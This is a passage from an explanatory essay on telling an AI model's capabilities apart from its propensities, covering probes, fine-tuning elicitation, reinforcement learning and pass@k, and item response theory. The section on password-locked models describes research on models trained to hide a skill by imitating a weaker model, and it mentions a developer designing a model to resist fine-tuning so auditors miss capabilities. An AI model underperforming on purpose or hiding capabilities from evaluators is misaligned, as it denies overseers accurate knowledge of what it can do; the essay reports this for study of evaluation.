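They also replaced the part of a partly trained model that processes the instructions with the same part from the fully trained model. In runs where ordinary instructions eventually worked, this swap made them work about as early in training as the other methods did. Later training seems mainly to have connected the instructions to a skill the model already had.

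A test on CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces, comes closer to showing a skill that no input can elicit. Even after 2 million training steps, ordinary instructions never got the model to generate women wearing hats, a combination absent from its training data. Changing the model internally did produce such images, and the accuracy of this method rose clearly at around 500,000 steps. But this result alone does not rule out that some unusual instruction would also have worked.

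Language models may be more likely than image models to have skills that no prompt can elicit. Words can't be adjusted by small amounts the way a pixel's colour can, so a useful change to the activations may have no equivalent in text.

### Answers that models recognise but never give

For language models, the best-known evidence comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They asked whether models hold more factual knowledge than their outputs express, and they measured both with the same formula. Suppose that some method gives a score to each possible answer to a question. The model's knowledge of the answer, relative to that method, is

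$$K = \frac{\text{number of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{number of correct–incorrect pairs}}$$

They used three "external" scoring methods, which rely only on token probabilities: the probability that the model generates the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of the word "True" when the prompt asks whether the answer is correct. The "internal" method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results. They trained it on other questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

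One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The question is tricky because BMW makes an engine called the B58. Of six candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" were correct and four were wrong, which gives eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the probability that Gemma 2, a Google model, would generate them put the correct answer first in three of the eight pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five pairs, and using the probe did so in all eight.

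The full study covered about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and added the correct answer if the model had not produced it. The probe beat every external method for every model and type of question. Its $K$ was on average 40 per cent higher than the best external method's, ranging from 14 per cent higher for Llama to 57 per cent higher for Gemma.

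For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had not generated it once in 1,000 tries. The figure was 7.2 per cent without the questions where the model had generated another wording of the correct answer or where the correct answer's probability was 1 per cent or more. This looks like knowledge that the models had but could not express.

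The result is weaker evidence against the functional view than it seems. Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge as an internal score that beats *all* external ones, but they could test only three. A tester could get many more from the input-output function by rewording the question about truth or putting worked examples before it. Zero successes in 1,000 tries are also compatible with a success probability of up to about 0.3 per cent, and all the tries used one prompt. The probe's task was also easier than the model's, in the way that recognising a name is easier than recalling it. The probe only had to pick out a correct answer that somebody else had supplied, whereas the model had to produce it.

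A later study suggests that different prompts can bring out much of the knowledge that looks hidden in a model. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using only the models' outputs. They count a fact as "encoded" if the model usually gets it right in at least one of two tests that supply the Wikipedia text leading up to it, and as "known" if the model usually gets it right on each of four questions without that text.

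GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without step-by-step thinking. With thinking, models recalled 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall without it. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context may elicit knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals. They did not test this on the facts that Gekhman and colleagues found to be hidden, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

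*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses an even smaller cue: the model gets only the first token of the correct answer and has to produce the rest. Any first token narrows down the possible answers, so the test compares the correct first token with wrong ones that were equally likely before the cue and begin the same type of answer.

### A verdict lost at the last step

A network's activations may contain the right answer even when the network doesn't output it. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), one probe predicted the correct option and another predicted the option the model would choose. The second probe was often more than 90 per cent accurate. The activations therefore carried both answers, which often differed.

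In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) traced where the right answer gets lost. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model with 0.6 billion weights, 1,200 logical conclusions, each with its premises. Half of the conclusions followed from their premises, and a single change made each of the others invalid. The model had to answer YES or NO, and it answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50 per cent.

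The scores behind these answers were much more informative. With greedy sampling restricted to the two words, the model answers YES whenever the margin

$$m = \text{score of YES} - \text{score of NO}$$

is above zero. It was above zero every time, but it was usually higher for valid conclusions. Suppose that a valid conclusion has a margin of 5 and an invalid one has a margin of 1.5. The model answers YES to both, but a tester who accepts YES only for margins above 3 gets both right. Villuri and colleagues fitted a threshold of this kind on some logical structures and tested it on others. Accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent.

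They measured how well each method ranked the conclusions by the chance that a random valid conclusion scores higher than a random invalid one. This measure, called AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. They also tested larger models from the same family:

| Measurement | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
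| AUC of a probe on the activations | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The function $p_\theta$ returns scores, so the margin is already part of the input-output function. Most of the information that seemed hidden inside the smallest model was in its outputs, and greedy sampling discarded it. Adding four worked examples to the prompt also raised accuracy, to 81.4 per cent, mostly by shifting the margins so that zero became a sensible threshold. When the model could reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering, it reached 90.2 per cent, about the same as the probe's 89.8 per cent. The model may have worked out the answers afresh while reasoning, so this result does not prove that it was using the information the probe had detected.

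The probe still had a small advantage at every model size. The gap was larger on a task in which an ant moves around a grid and the model has to judge a statement about where it ends up. For paths of two or three steps, the smallest model's margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe had an AUC of 0.704. For longer paths both were close to guessing, so the method does not find hidden knowledge everywhere. The models were small and the tasks were synthetic. The results do not show that thresholds explain the gap Gekhman and colleagues found, especially since $K$ depends only on how a method ranks the answers, and applying one threshold to all of them would not change the ranking.

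### What a probe can show

A probe, which is a classifier trained on a network's activations, may succeed because of what it learned in its own training rather than what the network computes. After a network reads a chess position, for example, its activations contain information about where the pieces are. A large enough probe could learn to play chess and work out the best move from that information, even if nothing in the network had computed that move.

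Hewitt and Liang proposed the *control task* in 2019 to check whether a probe is learning the task itself. They train the same type of probe to predict labels assigned to words at random. The network cannot represent these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. If it does almost as well on them as on the real labels, its success on the real task is weak evidence about the network. Linear probes are popular partly because they can learn less by themselves. Testing a probe on new kinds of questions also helps. For example, Villuri and colleagues always tested their logic probe on a logical structure it had not seen in training.

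These checks do not rule out the possibility that the probe relies on clues in the text. A false conclusion may sound odd, in which case neither the probe nor the network needs to do any logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, their probe's AUC fell only from 0.962 to 0.817, which means much of its success did not depend on the premises. Removing the premises lowered the AUC much more, from 0.915 to 0.592, when the invalid conclusions used the same words as the valid ones with the roles swapped. In those cases the network must have represented something about how the conclusion related to the premises.

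In another experiment, models wrote their own conclusions, and probes were trained to predict which ones were correct. Ten simple features of the text, such as length and format, predicted correctness about as well as the probes or better. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are visible without looking inside the network.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either the model's own activations or those of other models that had read the same question. On complete test sets, the other models' activations worked about as well for mathematics and, for two of the three models, for facts, partly because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On questions where two models differed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5 per cent for facts but none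 for mathematics. So a probe can detect something specific to one network's knowledge, but the effect is modest, and probing without this comparison could easily exaggerate it.

Even with all of these controls, a probe shows only that information is present in the activations. To find out whether the network uses that information, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes, as Davies and colleagues do. In the chess example, a probe would find the best move with perfect accuracy, but changing the encoded move would not change the output.

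### Where the output is drawn

Treating the token scores as the network's output is a choice. We could equally treat the activations as part of the output and define a longer function. If $a_1(x), \ldots, a_L(x)$ are the activations in the network's $L$ layers, then

$$F(x) = \big(a_1(x), \ldots, a_L(x), z(x)\big)$$

is also a function of the input, and the weights determine it completely. The enlarged chess network and the original have the same $z$ but different $F$. What a probe finds is a fact about $F$. If capability is a fact about $F$, the enlarged network can find the best move, and if it is a fact about $z$, it cannot.

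If we count only the final text as output, Qwen3-0.6B could not tell valid conclusions from invalid ones without worked examples or reasoning. If we count the scores, it could do so fairly well, and if we count the activations, better still. These claims are compatible because each is about a different output of the same computation.

Which output to test depends on who will use the model. Someone who types questions into a chatbot gets text. A customer who also gets token probabilities can apply a threshold to them. Anyone who has the weights can attach a probe or, like Park and colleagues, change the activations directly, which makes the activations an extra input. A developer worried about theft of its weights therefore has reason to test more than the text its product would give customers.

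Extending the output creates a problem similar to that of unrestricted prompts. If a model counts as able to do whatever some readout of its activations can do, then any network that preserves the board position counts as able to play chess, because the readout could contain a chess engine. A capability claim about $F$ must therefore limit what the readout may contribute, just as a claim about $z$ must limit the prompt.

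$F$ does not capture everything inside a network either. Suppose the engineer had multiplied the chess engine's input by zero instead of its output. The engine would then receive the same blank input whatever anyone typed, so the best move would never appear in its activations, and no probe on them could find it. Changing one weight from 0 to 1 would still make the model play excellent chess.

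## What a small change to the weights shows

An engineer who knows that a single zero weight cancels a chess engine's output can switch the engine on by changing that weight. Evaluators almost never know this much about a real network, so they use training to find the right edit. They fine-tune the model on examples of a task and test it again, and if it now succeeds, they often conclude that it could already do the task. On the face of it, this is a mistake, because fine-tuning changes the weights, so the network that passes the test computes a different function from the original.

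Very short training is stronger evidence that the learner already had most of the knowledge. If a woman reads one page of Portuguese and then speaks the language fluently, she must have known most of it already, because one page contains too little to teach it. Similarly, fine-tuning produces the new weights from the original weights and the training examples. An example answer of 500 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, carries at most about 8,300 bits, or one kilobyte. If training on that one answer turns a model that writes broken programs into one that solves hundreds of unrelated programming problems, most of its knowledge of programming almost certainly came from the original weights.

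But the original network could have had this knowledge in two ways. Some prompt might have made it write working programs, in which case the capability was already in its input-output function and training only saved the evaluator from having to find the prompt. Or perhaps no prompt would have worked, and the network's weights were only close to those of a network that can do the task.

The chess network is close to playing well, although no prompt makes it do so, and training would make the needed edit almost at once. Suppose the network gives the best move in some position a probability of 5 per cent. A training step changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the logarithm of that probability. For $g$, the weight whose value of 0 cancels the engine, that effect is 20 × (1 − 0.05), or 19. With a step size of 0.01, $g$ rises to 0.19, which multiplies the odds of the best move by $e^{3.8}$,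 or about 45, and raises its probability to about 70 per cent. Since the engine works in every position, the network now plays better in all of them. The smaller network without the engine computes exactly the same function before training, but the same step would at most teach it something about one position.

How easily a network learns a task therefore depends on more than its input-output function. But ease of learning describes what the network would become with training, and neither chess network will play well while its weights stay fixed.

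### A definition that includes fine-tuning

Some researchers count what a little training would bring out as part of what a model can do. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper on OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wanted to identify when a model fails its users for reasons other than lack of skill. An appendix calls a model misaligned if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, although it is capable of both outputting A and telling when the user wants A and when B. A misaligned model in this sense has a capability without the propensity to use it.

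They count a model as capable of a task if it has the "(possibly latent) capacity" to perform it, and they give two conditions, each of which is enough:

- Someone can get the model to do the task by prompting, by fine-tuning on much less data than its pre-training (the long initial training on text) used, by "model surgery", or by another technique that harnesses latent capabilities "rather than adding new capabilities".
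- The model is capable of some other task that it could not solve without doing this one.

Chen and colleagues applied the definition to 158 programming problems. They put three solved examples before each problem, either correct or subtly buggy. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. Instructing it to write correct code helped only a little. Codex's results after correct examples showed that it could write better code, so this part of the argument didn't need fine-tuning. To argue that Codex could also tell what the user wanted, Chen and colleagues assumed that it "could easily be fine-tuned" to detect the instruction.

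The definition has "various problems and subtleties", according to a footnote. One is that it excludes techniques that add capabilities, so applying it requires knowing whether fine-tuning has added a capability, which is often what an evaluator is trying to find out. The limit on data does not solve this. Ten billion tokens is only a thousandth of the data used to pre-train a model on ten trillion tokens, but it would fill about 100,000 books. A model that could answer questions about Hungarian law only after training on 100,000 books about it presumably learned the law from those books.

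The condition about a second task is difficult to apply using only a model's inputs and outputs. A model can tell whether the product of two numbers is even by looking at their last digits, so an evaluator can't conclude from a correct answer that it multiplied them. To know that a model solved one task by doing another, the evaluator usually has to know something about its internal computation.

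Even when a task does require some skill, the model may be unable to use that skill for anything else. A cricketer running to catch a ball responds to its path without being able to describe it, and might not be able to learn to. Similarly, one part of a model might compute a result that reaches the part that makes plans but not the part that answers questions. Neither prompts nor fine-tuning would then get the model to state the result. An evaluator who tried both and failed would be wrong to conclude that the model could not use this knowledge to outwit someone.

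This objection is a good reason to treat doing arithmetic and outputting arithmetic as different tasks, but it does not show that the model has a capability beyond its input-output function. The skill, unlike the chess engine, affects the model's plans, which are outputs, so the model would plan differently without it. An evaluator could test for the skill by setting problems that only a plan using the hidden result would solve. But by Chen and colleagues' definition, it would be unfair to call the model misaligned for not stating the result, because the model cannot state it.

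### Models that need a password

When fine-tuning gets an ordinary model to do a task, nobody can be sure whether a prompt would have worked on the original. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made models for which this was known. They trained each one to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password. Since the password worked, the capability was in the original input-output function whether or not fine-tuning elicited it.

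The tasks included programming, mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. When the answers were long texts, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Recovering it on the multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on problems from one subject usually restored performance on the others too, even in models that had a different password for each subject.

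In several cases fine-tuning did not fully recover a capability that was certainly there:

- On the task of explaining bugs, the models never matched their performance with the password, however many reference explanations they trained on.
- When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models ended up better than Llama but often well below what they could do with the password. More demonstrations did not close the gap.
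- When there were no demonstrations, only marks for right and wrong answers, training worked if the locked model sometimes answered correctly. In mathematics, the locked model was imitating one so poor that it found hardly any correct solutions for training to reward, and the results were much worse.

Failure to elicit a capability by fine-tuning is therefore weaker evidence than success. Greenblatt and colleagues add that real hidden capabilities may be harder to find than the ones they hid. A password is a simple rule, and the locking taught the models to imitate a specially trained model whenever the password was present, which may have made the skill easier to bring out. Very small networks locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock, though the amount was still small. A developer who wanted to hide a capability from auditors might also design the model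 to resist fine-tuning.

Greenblatt and colleagues say a model possesses a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that does not itself supply the skill. An instruction to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt containing a French–English dictionary is not. Under this definition, successful fine-tuning is evidence that a reasonable prompt exists. Chen and colleagues instead count a model as capable if it succeeds after a little fine-tuning, even if no prompt would work. An attacker who can only type prompts is limited to the capabilities a model possesses in Greenblatt and colleagues' sense, while someone who downloads or steals the weights can also fine-tune the model.

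### What a model can reach on a budget

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, try to define when training adds a capability. Because the softmax gives every token some probability, a model could in principle produce any behaviour before the training. They therefore define a model's *accessible support* as the set of behaviours it can practically produce with finite budgets for sampling, search and training. They call training that makes behaviours in this set more reliable capability elicitation, and training that enlarges the set capability creation.

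They apply this to a common form of reinforcement learning, in which a model earns a reward for good answers and a penalty for drifting away from its original probabilities. If $p_0(y \mid x)$ is the original probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, p_0(y \mid x) \, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

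where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probabilities are the old ones, reweighted by reward. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

| Chance of a correct answer before | Chance after ideal training |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% |
| 1 in a million | 2% |
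| 1 in a billion | 0.002% |

After training, a model that solved a problem once in a thousand tries may solve it nearly every time. Someone who tested it once before training and once after would think it had acquired a new skill, but a user willing to try many times could already have got the answer. Li and Liu call this *tail reweighting* and warn that people often mistake it for creation. The lower rows overstate what training can do in practice, because in real training the model learns only from answers it happens to produce. If a correct answer comes up once in a billion tries, it will probably never appear during training to be rewarded.

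In their account, creation requires something that changes which answers the model tries, such as search, tools, feedback on intermediate steps, or demonstrations from a stronger model. They describe behaviours "behind barriers", which the model reaches only through a series of unlikely steps. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right one time in ten. It will then produce the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts. But if a checker can confirm each step, the search can keep every correct step and retry only the next one, so it needs only about 100 attempts at single steps.

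This also shows why the boundary moves. Someone who could only sample complete answers could not in practice have found the ten-step solution, but someone with the checker could have found it easily using the same weights. Li and Liu accept that accessible support depends on the sampling method, the means of checking answers and the amount of computation. This makes it much like the set of tasks a model can do with a given elicitation set. The same training can therefore "create" a capability relative to one budget and only elicit it relative to a larger one.

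Li and Liu also argue that the name of a training method does not determine whether it creates a capability. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, can create one if the examples come from a stronger model or a long search. Reinforcement learning may only make existing answers more likely.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability

The largest dispute of this kind concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes many answers to each problem, a program marks them right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. This usually makes the model much better at solving mathematics and programming problems in a single try. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether it also lets the model solve problems that the *base model*,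 the model before this training, could not.

Yue and colleagues compared the base models with their trained versions by pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva benchmark, for example, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version in 128 tries. The base models also already gave fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training makes models more efficient at finding solutions the base model can already produce, and often shrinks the range of problems they can solve.

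Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses explained this pattern, since a wrong argument sometimes ends in the right number. They read the base model's successful answers to 25 very hard problems from a set of school mathematics questions, and for 24 of the problems at least one answer had correct reasoning. The base models also needed only 128 to 1,024 tries, far too few for random tokens to produce a solution.

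Later work has made the result more precise and somewhat weaker. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026), Chen Yang points out that the error bars in such comparisons were often missing or of the wrong kind. He tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Only one showed a statistically supported crossing, and it was no longer supported after a correction for multiple testing. The token limits also distorted the comparison, because base models write longer answers and run out of tokens more often.

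In a test on 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens, two models with 1.5 billion weights fell behind their base model somewhere between 11 and 63 tries. One of them was ProRL, whose developers had reported that much longer training enlarges the set of problems a model can solve. Two models with 7 billion weights did not fall behind. Yang also trained his own models and tested them with up to 4,096 tries at each of 3,000 problems. All four trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at around 200 tries and stayed behind, while the one trained on example solutions stayed ahead throughout.

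His results also show that training does not simply favour easy problems over hard ones. The base model solved two competition problems equally often, 14 times in 128. After training, it solved one 105 times and never solved the other. On average, training helped with hard problems. The losses came from 2 to 3 per cent of the problems the base model could solve, on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer.

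The averages can cross even when some gains are real, because a model can learn to solve a few new problems while losing more old ones. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) looked for such gains in 20 public models. Yang divided each improvement on a single try into three parts: finishing the answer before the tokens run out, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the base model had finished and got wrong eight times out of eight. After subtracting the reverse cases, the last part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of problems. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model solved, five (3.5 per cent) held up after resampling and closer reading.

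With only eight tries, this method should, if anything, make it easy to conclude that training creates new capabilities. The gains from finishing answers were often large, but giving the base model more tokens removed most of them. On problems chosen because training had helped under a 4,000-token limit, raising the limit to 64,000 increased the base models' score from 44 to 80 per cent, above the trained models' 68 per cent.

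*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training, gives a recent example of the original pattern. After reinforcement learning, a model with 14 billion weights scored 2.1 points higher on a single try, but its pass@64 fell from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. The account concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do. One training run is too little evidence for a general rule, especially given Chen Yang's findings on apparent crossings.

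### Problems that the base model never solved

The clearest contrary result comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), in which a model with 4 billion weights solved none of a family of puzzles in 128 tries each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of them. If the figure covers the 100 test puzzles, the base model's average success rate was probably below about 0.02 per cent per try. Even at that rate, 10,000 tries would usually include a success, so the result does not show that the base model would fail however many tries it had. But judged by the number of tries that Yue and colleagues allowed in most of their tests, training created the ability to solve these puzzles.

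Reinforcement learning can reward progress towards a correct answer even when the model never produces one. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models learned to solve problems they had never solved before, provided that researchers could give finer-grained rewards than right or wrong. Its own results point to another obstacle, since models failed to learn some problems even though they sometimes earned the reward.

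In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai and Shao (2026) tested models that use tools, varying both the number of tries and the number of rounds in which the agent could interact with its environment. On tasks that required combining several steps, the trained agent's lead over the base model grew with the number of tries, the opposite of the usual crossing. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data made the agent worse on these tasks, so the data alone does not explain the gain. This fits Li and Liu's account, since an agent that acts differently early on also receives different information later. Yue and colleagues had suggested interaction over many turns as a way past the limits they found.

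Other researchers study whether training teaches models to combine skills they already have. Combining skills could let a model solve more problems even if training only reweights its answers. Suppose again that a model gets each step right one time in ten. It solves one-step problems often enough to earn rewards, and training on them might raise its success on each step to 90 per cent. If the improvement carries over to longer problems, its chance of solving a ten-step problem rises from one in ten billion to about 35 per cent. The same training would then elicit an existing capability on one-step problems and create a new one on ten-step problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds complex skills in roughly this way.

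The evidence on whether the improvement carries over is mixed. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example using 3, 7 and 2 to make 20 as (3 + 7) × 2. The models learned to handle more numbers than they had trained on and to combine operations in unfamiliar patterns. In *OMEGA* (2025), by contrast, models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and their scores stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

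These findings might be reconciled if models need some practice in combining skills before reinforcement learning can extend that ability. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts worked well if earlier fine-tuning had included two-part problems. Without those, it brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part. But in an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, models learned to combine skills through reinforcement learning alone, so the necessary conditions are still unclear.

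Theory supports a limit on what reinforcement learning can add to a base model, but a looser one than it may seem. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a proof by Foster and colleagues that, in many cases, reinforcement learning needs a base model that already gives good answers enough probability. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a related proof that a family of algorithms cannot make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. A softmax never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the limit depends on how many answers the trainer can sample. The survey calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that reinforcement learning may bring out new behaviour mainly on problems near the edge of what the base model can do.

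As of late 2026, the evidence supports Yue and colleagues on the kind of training they studied. When publicly available models are trained on mathematics with a reward for the final answer, most of the gain comes from answering more reliably and finishing on time. The stronger claim that reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond what its base model could practically do is probably false, given the results on puzzles and tool-using agents. The largest models in the studies by Yue, Chen Yang and Shan Yang have 32 billion weights, so it is hard to know how far their results apply to the much larger training runs at leading AI companies.

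### Examples, bits and computation

These results don't suggest a sharp line between eliciting a capability and creating one. A base model may solve a problem once in ten tries, once in ten thousand or once in ten billion, and training can raise any of these rates. The amount of training a skill requires also varies, from a single demonstration to a library's worth of text. The extremes are easy to tell apart, but classifying the cases in between requires choosing a quantity to measure and a threshold.

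The number of examples is the easiest quantity to report, but it compares tasks poorly because some examples contain much more information than others. The password-locked models needed a few hundred answers on multiple-choice questions, but often only one long demonstration on other tasks. An answer to a four-option question carries at most 2 bits, so 300 answers carry at most 600 bits, which may be less than one page of code. Measured in bits, the multiple-choice questions might not have been the harder case.

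*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) proposes measuring the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of performance with access to that model. The program might contain a prompt, some training examples, or a compressed change to the weights. For mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions, a few kilobytes were sometimes enough to get strong performance from pre-trained models, but it often took megabytes or gigabytes. After further training, the same performance often took less than a kilobyte.

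These lengths are upper bounds, since a shorter program might exist that nobody has found. They still usefully describe the effect of the further training, which made strong performance reachable with a much shorter program. By comparison, the limit set by Chen and colleagues is lenient. Ten trillion tokens of pre-training data take up about 20 terabytes at 16.6 bits each, so a change of one gigabyte would easily count as small.

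A related measure looks at how fast a model learns. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) adds up how many bits the model needs to encode each answer just before it trains on it, and subtracts the bits that the final model would need for the same answers:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{P_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i)} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{P_n(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

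Here $P_{i-1}$ is the model after $i - 1$ examples and $P_n$ is the final one. The difference measures how much predictive information the weights have absorbed from the data. Suppose a model needs 10 bits for the first answer, 4 for the second and 1 for each of the next 98. It uses 112 bits in total, and the final model would use 100 for the same answers, so the weights have absorbed 12. Another model improves steadily from 10 bits to 1 over 100 answers, using about 550 bits and absorbing about 450. Both end up equally good, but the first probably only had to identify the task, while the second had to learn it.

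Counting the bits needed to give a network a skill leaves out the computation needed. The rules of Go fit on a page, and programs have become stronger than any human by playing against themselves and keeping what wins, with hardly any outside information about good play. If we counted only bits, we would have to say that an untrained network can already play Go, just as a random network can compute almost anything given the right soft prompt. Turning the untrained network into a strong player takes an enormous amount of computation, so a measure of how close a network is to having a skill has to include both bits and computation. The same problem arises on a smaller scale in reinforcement learning on mathematics. Marking an answer right or wrong supplies at most one bit, so a million marked answers supply at most 125 kilobytes, but generating those answers takes a great deal of computing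 time.

An evaluator can also test whether fine-tuning elicited a skill or taught it by fine-tuning a second network that probably lacks the skill, such as a copy of the model from early in its pre-training. Both networks get the same examples and the same amount of computation. If the early copy learns the task just as quickly, the examples probably taught the skill. If it stays far behind, the later weights contained something that made the task easy to learn. The comparison can't show whether any prompt would have brought that out without changing the weights.

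## Whether separating the two predicts behaviour better

Even if capability and propensity are both summaries of one function, separating them may help people predict what a model will do. Temperature and pressure both summarise the motion of a gas's molecules, but physicists need both to calculate its density. Researchers have begun to test whether capability and propensity are useful in the same way.

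### Capability as an inferred quantity

A benchmark score is a poor guide to how a model will do on harder or easier tasks. Psychologists have long had the same problem with tests of people. Many treat an ability as a *latent construct*, a quantity that researchers can't observe directly but infer from a pattern of test results and use to predict further results.

The usual tool is *item response theory*, a family of formulas that compare a test taker's ability with the difficulty of a question. In a common version, a model of ability level $\ell$ succeeds at a question of difficulty $b$ with probability

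$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\ell - b)}}$$

where $a$ controls how quickly success falls as questions get harder. Suppose that $a$ is 1 and that a model solves 73 per cent of questions at difficulty 1 and 50 per cent at difficulty 2. These results fit a level of 2. The formula then predicts that the model will solve 27 per cent of questions at difficulty 3 and 12 per cent at difficulty 4. A benchmark split evenly between difficulties 1 and 2 would give it a score of about 62 per cent, and one split between 3 and 4 would give it about 19 per cent, but the level behind both scores is the same. METR's time horizon uses a curve of this form, with the logarithm of the time a person needs as the difficulty.

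These predictions can fail. If the model solved 60 per cent of the questions at difficulty 4, a single level would describe it badly. An evaluator works out the level from outputs alone, so two networks with the same input-output function would get the same level on the same test. Saying that a model has a certain level means that its function is regular enough for one number to predict many of its values.

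The formula needs a difficulty for each question. Traditionally, researchers estimate difficulties and abilities together from the results of a group of test takers, so a question's difficulty depends on who was in the group. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a method that rates the questions themselves against written scales, so the ratings stay the same when stronger models arrive. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues explain that the scales cover 18 kinds of demand, such as quantitative reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and the time a competent person would need. A language model applied them to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A model's successes and failures then determine its level on each scale, and a separate program called an *assessor* can use the ratings to predict whether the model will succeed at a new question.

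### Factors found across 29 models

An older approach is to look for capabilities in the scores alone, using factor analysis, a statistical method for explaining many correlated scores by a few hidden quantities. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied it to the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. Models that did well on one task tended to do well on others, with an average correlation of 0.56. Three factors accounted for 82 per cent of the variation, and Burnell and colleagues interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (predicting the next token). The statistical fit was poor, as they expected with so few models, but a second method produced much the same factors.

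Their results also support Grey and Segerie's point that a score for truthfulness partly reflects capability. Two of the tasks were BBQ, a test of social bias, and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Both depended on the reasoning factor at least as strongly as school mathematics did, so ranking these models by bias or truthfulness would largely have meant ranking them by reasoning. Burnell and colleagues suggest that this is because a model has to reason its way to the right answer on these tests instead of relying on stored associations.

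However, the factors describe differences between models and need not be parts of any one network. Large cities have more cinemas, hospitals and burglaries than small ones. Factor analysis would find a single factor behind all three, roughly population, even though no single part of a city produces them all. The comprehension factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, so it may partly reflect how large a model each developer could afford. A skill that all 29 models had to the same degree would not have shown up as a factor. Burnell and colleagues suggest that the models "might share a common underlying cognitive structure", but their data cannot establish this.

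### Too little or too much

Because a model can have too much or too little of a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each question an *ideal band* of propensity levels, from $b_l$ to $b_u$, and replace the single curve with the product of two:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{\sigma\big(a'(\ell - b_l)\big)\;\sigma\big(a'(b_u - \ell)\big)}{\sigma(a' r)^2}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

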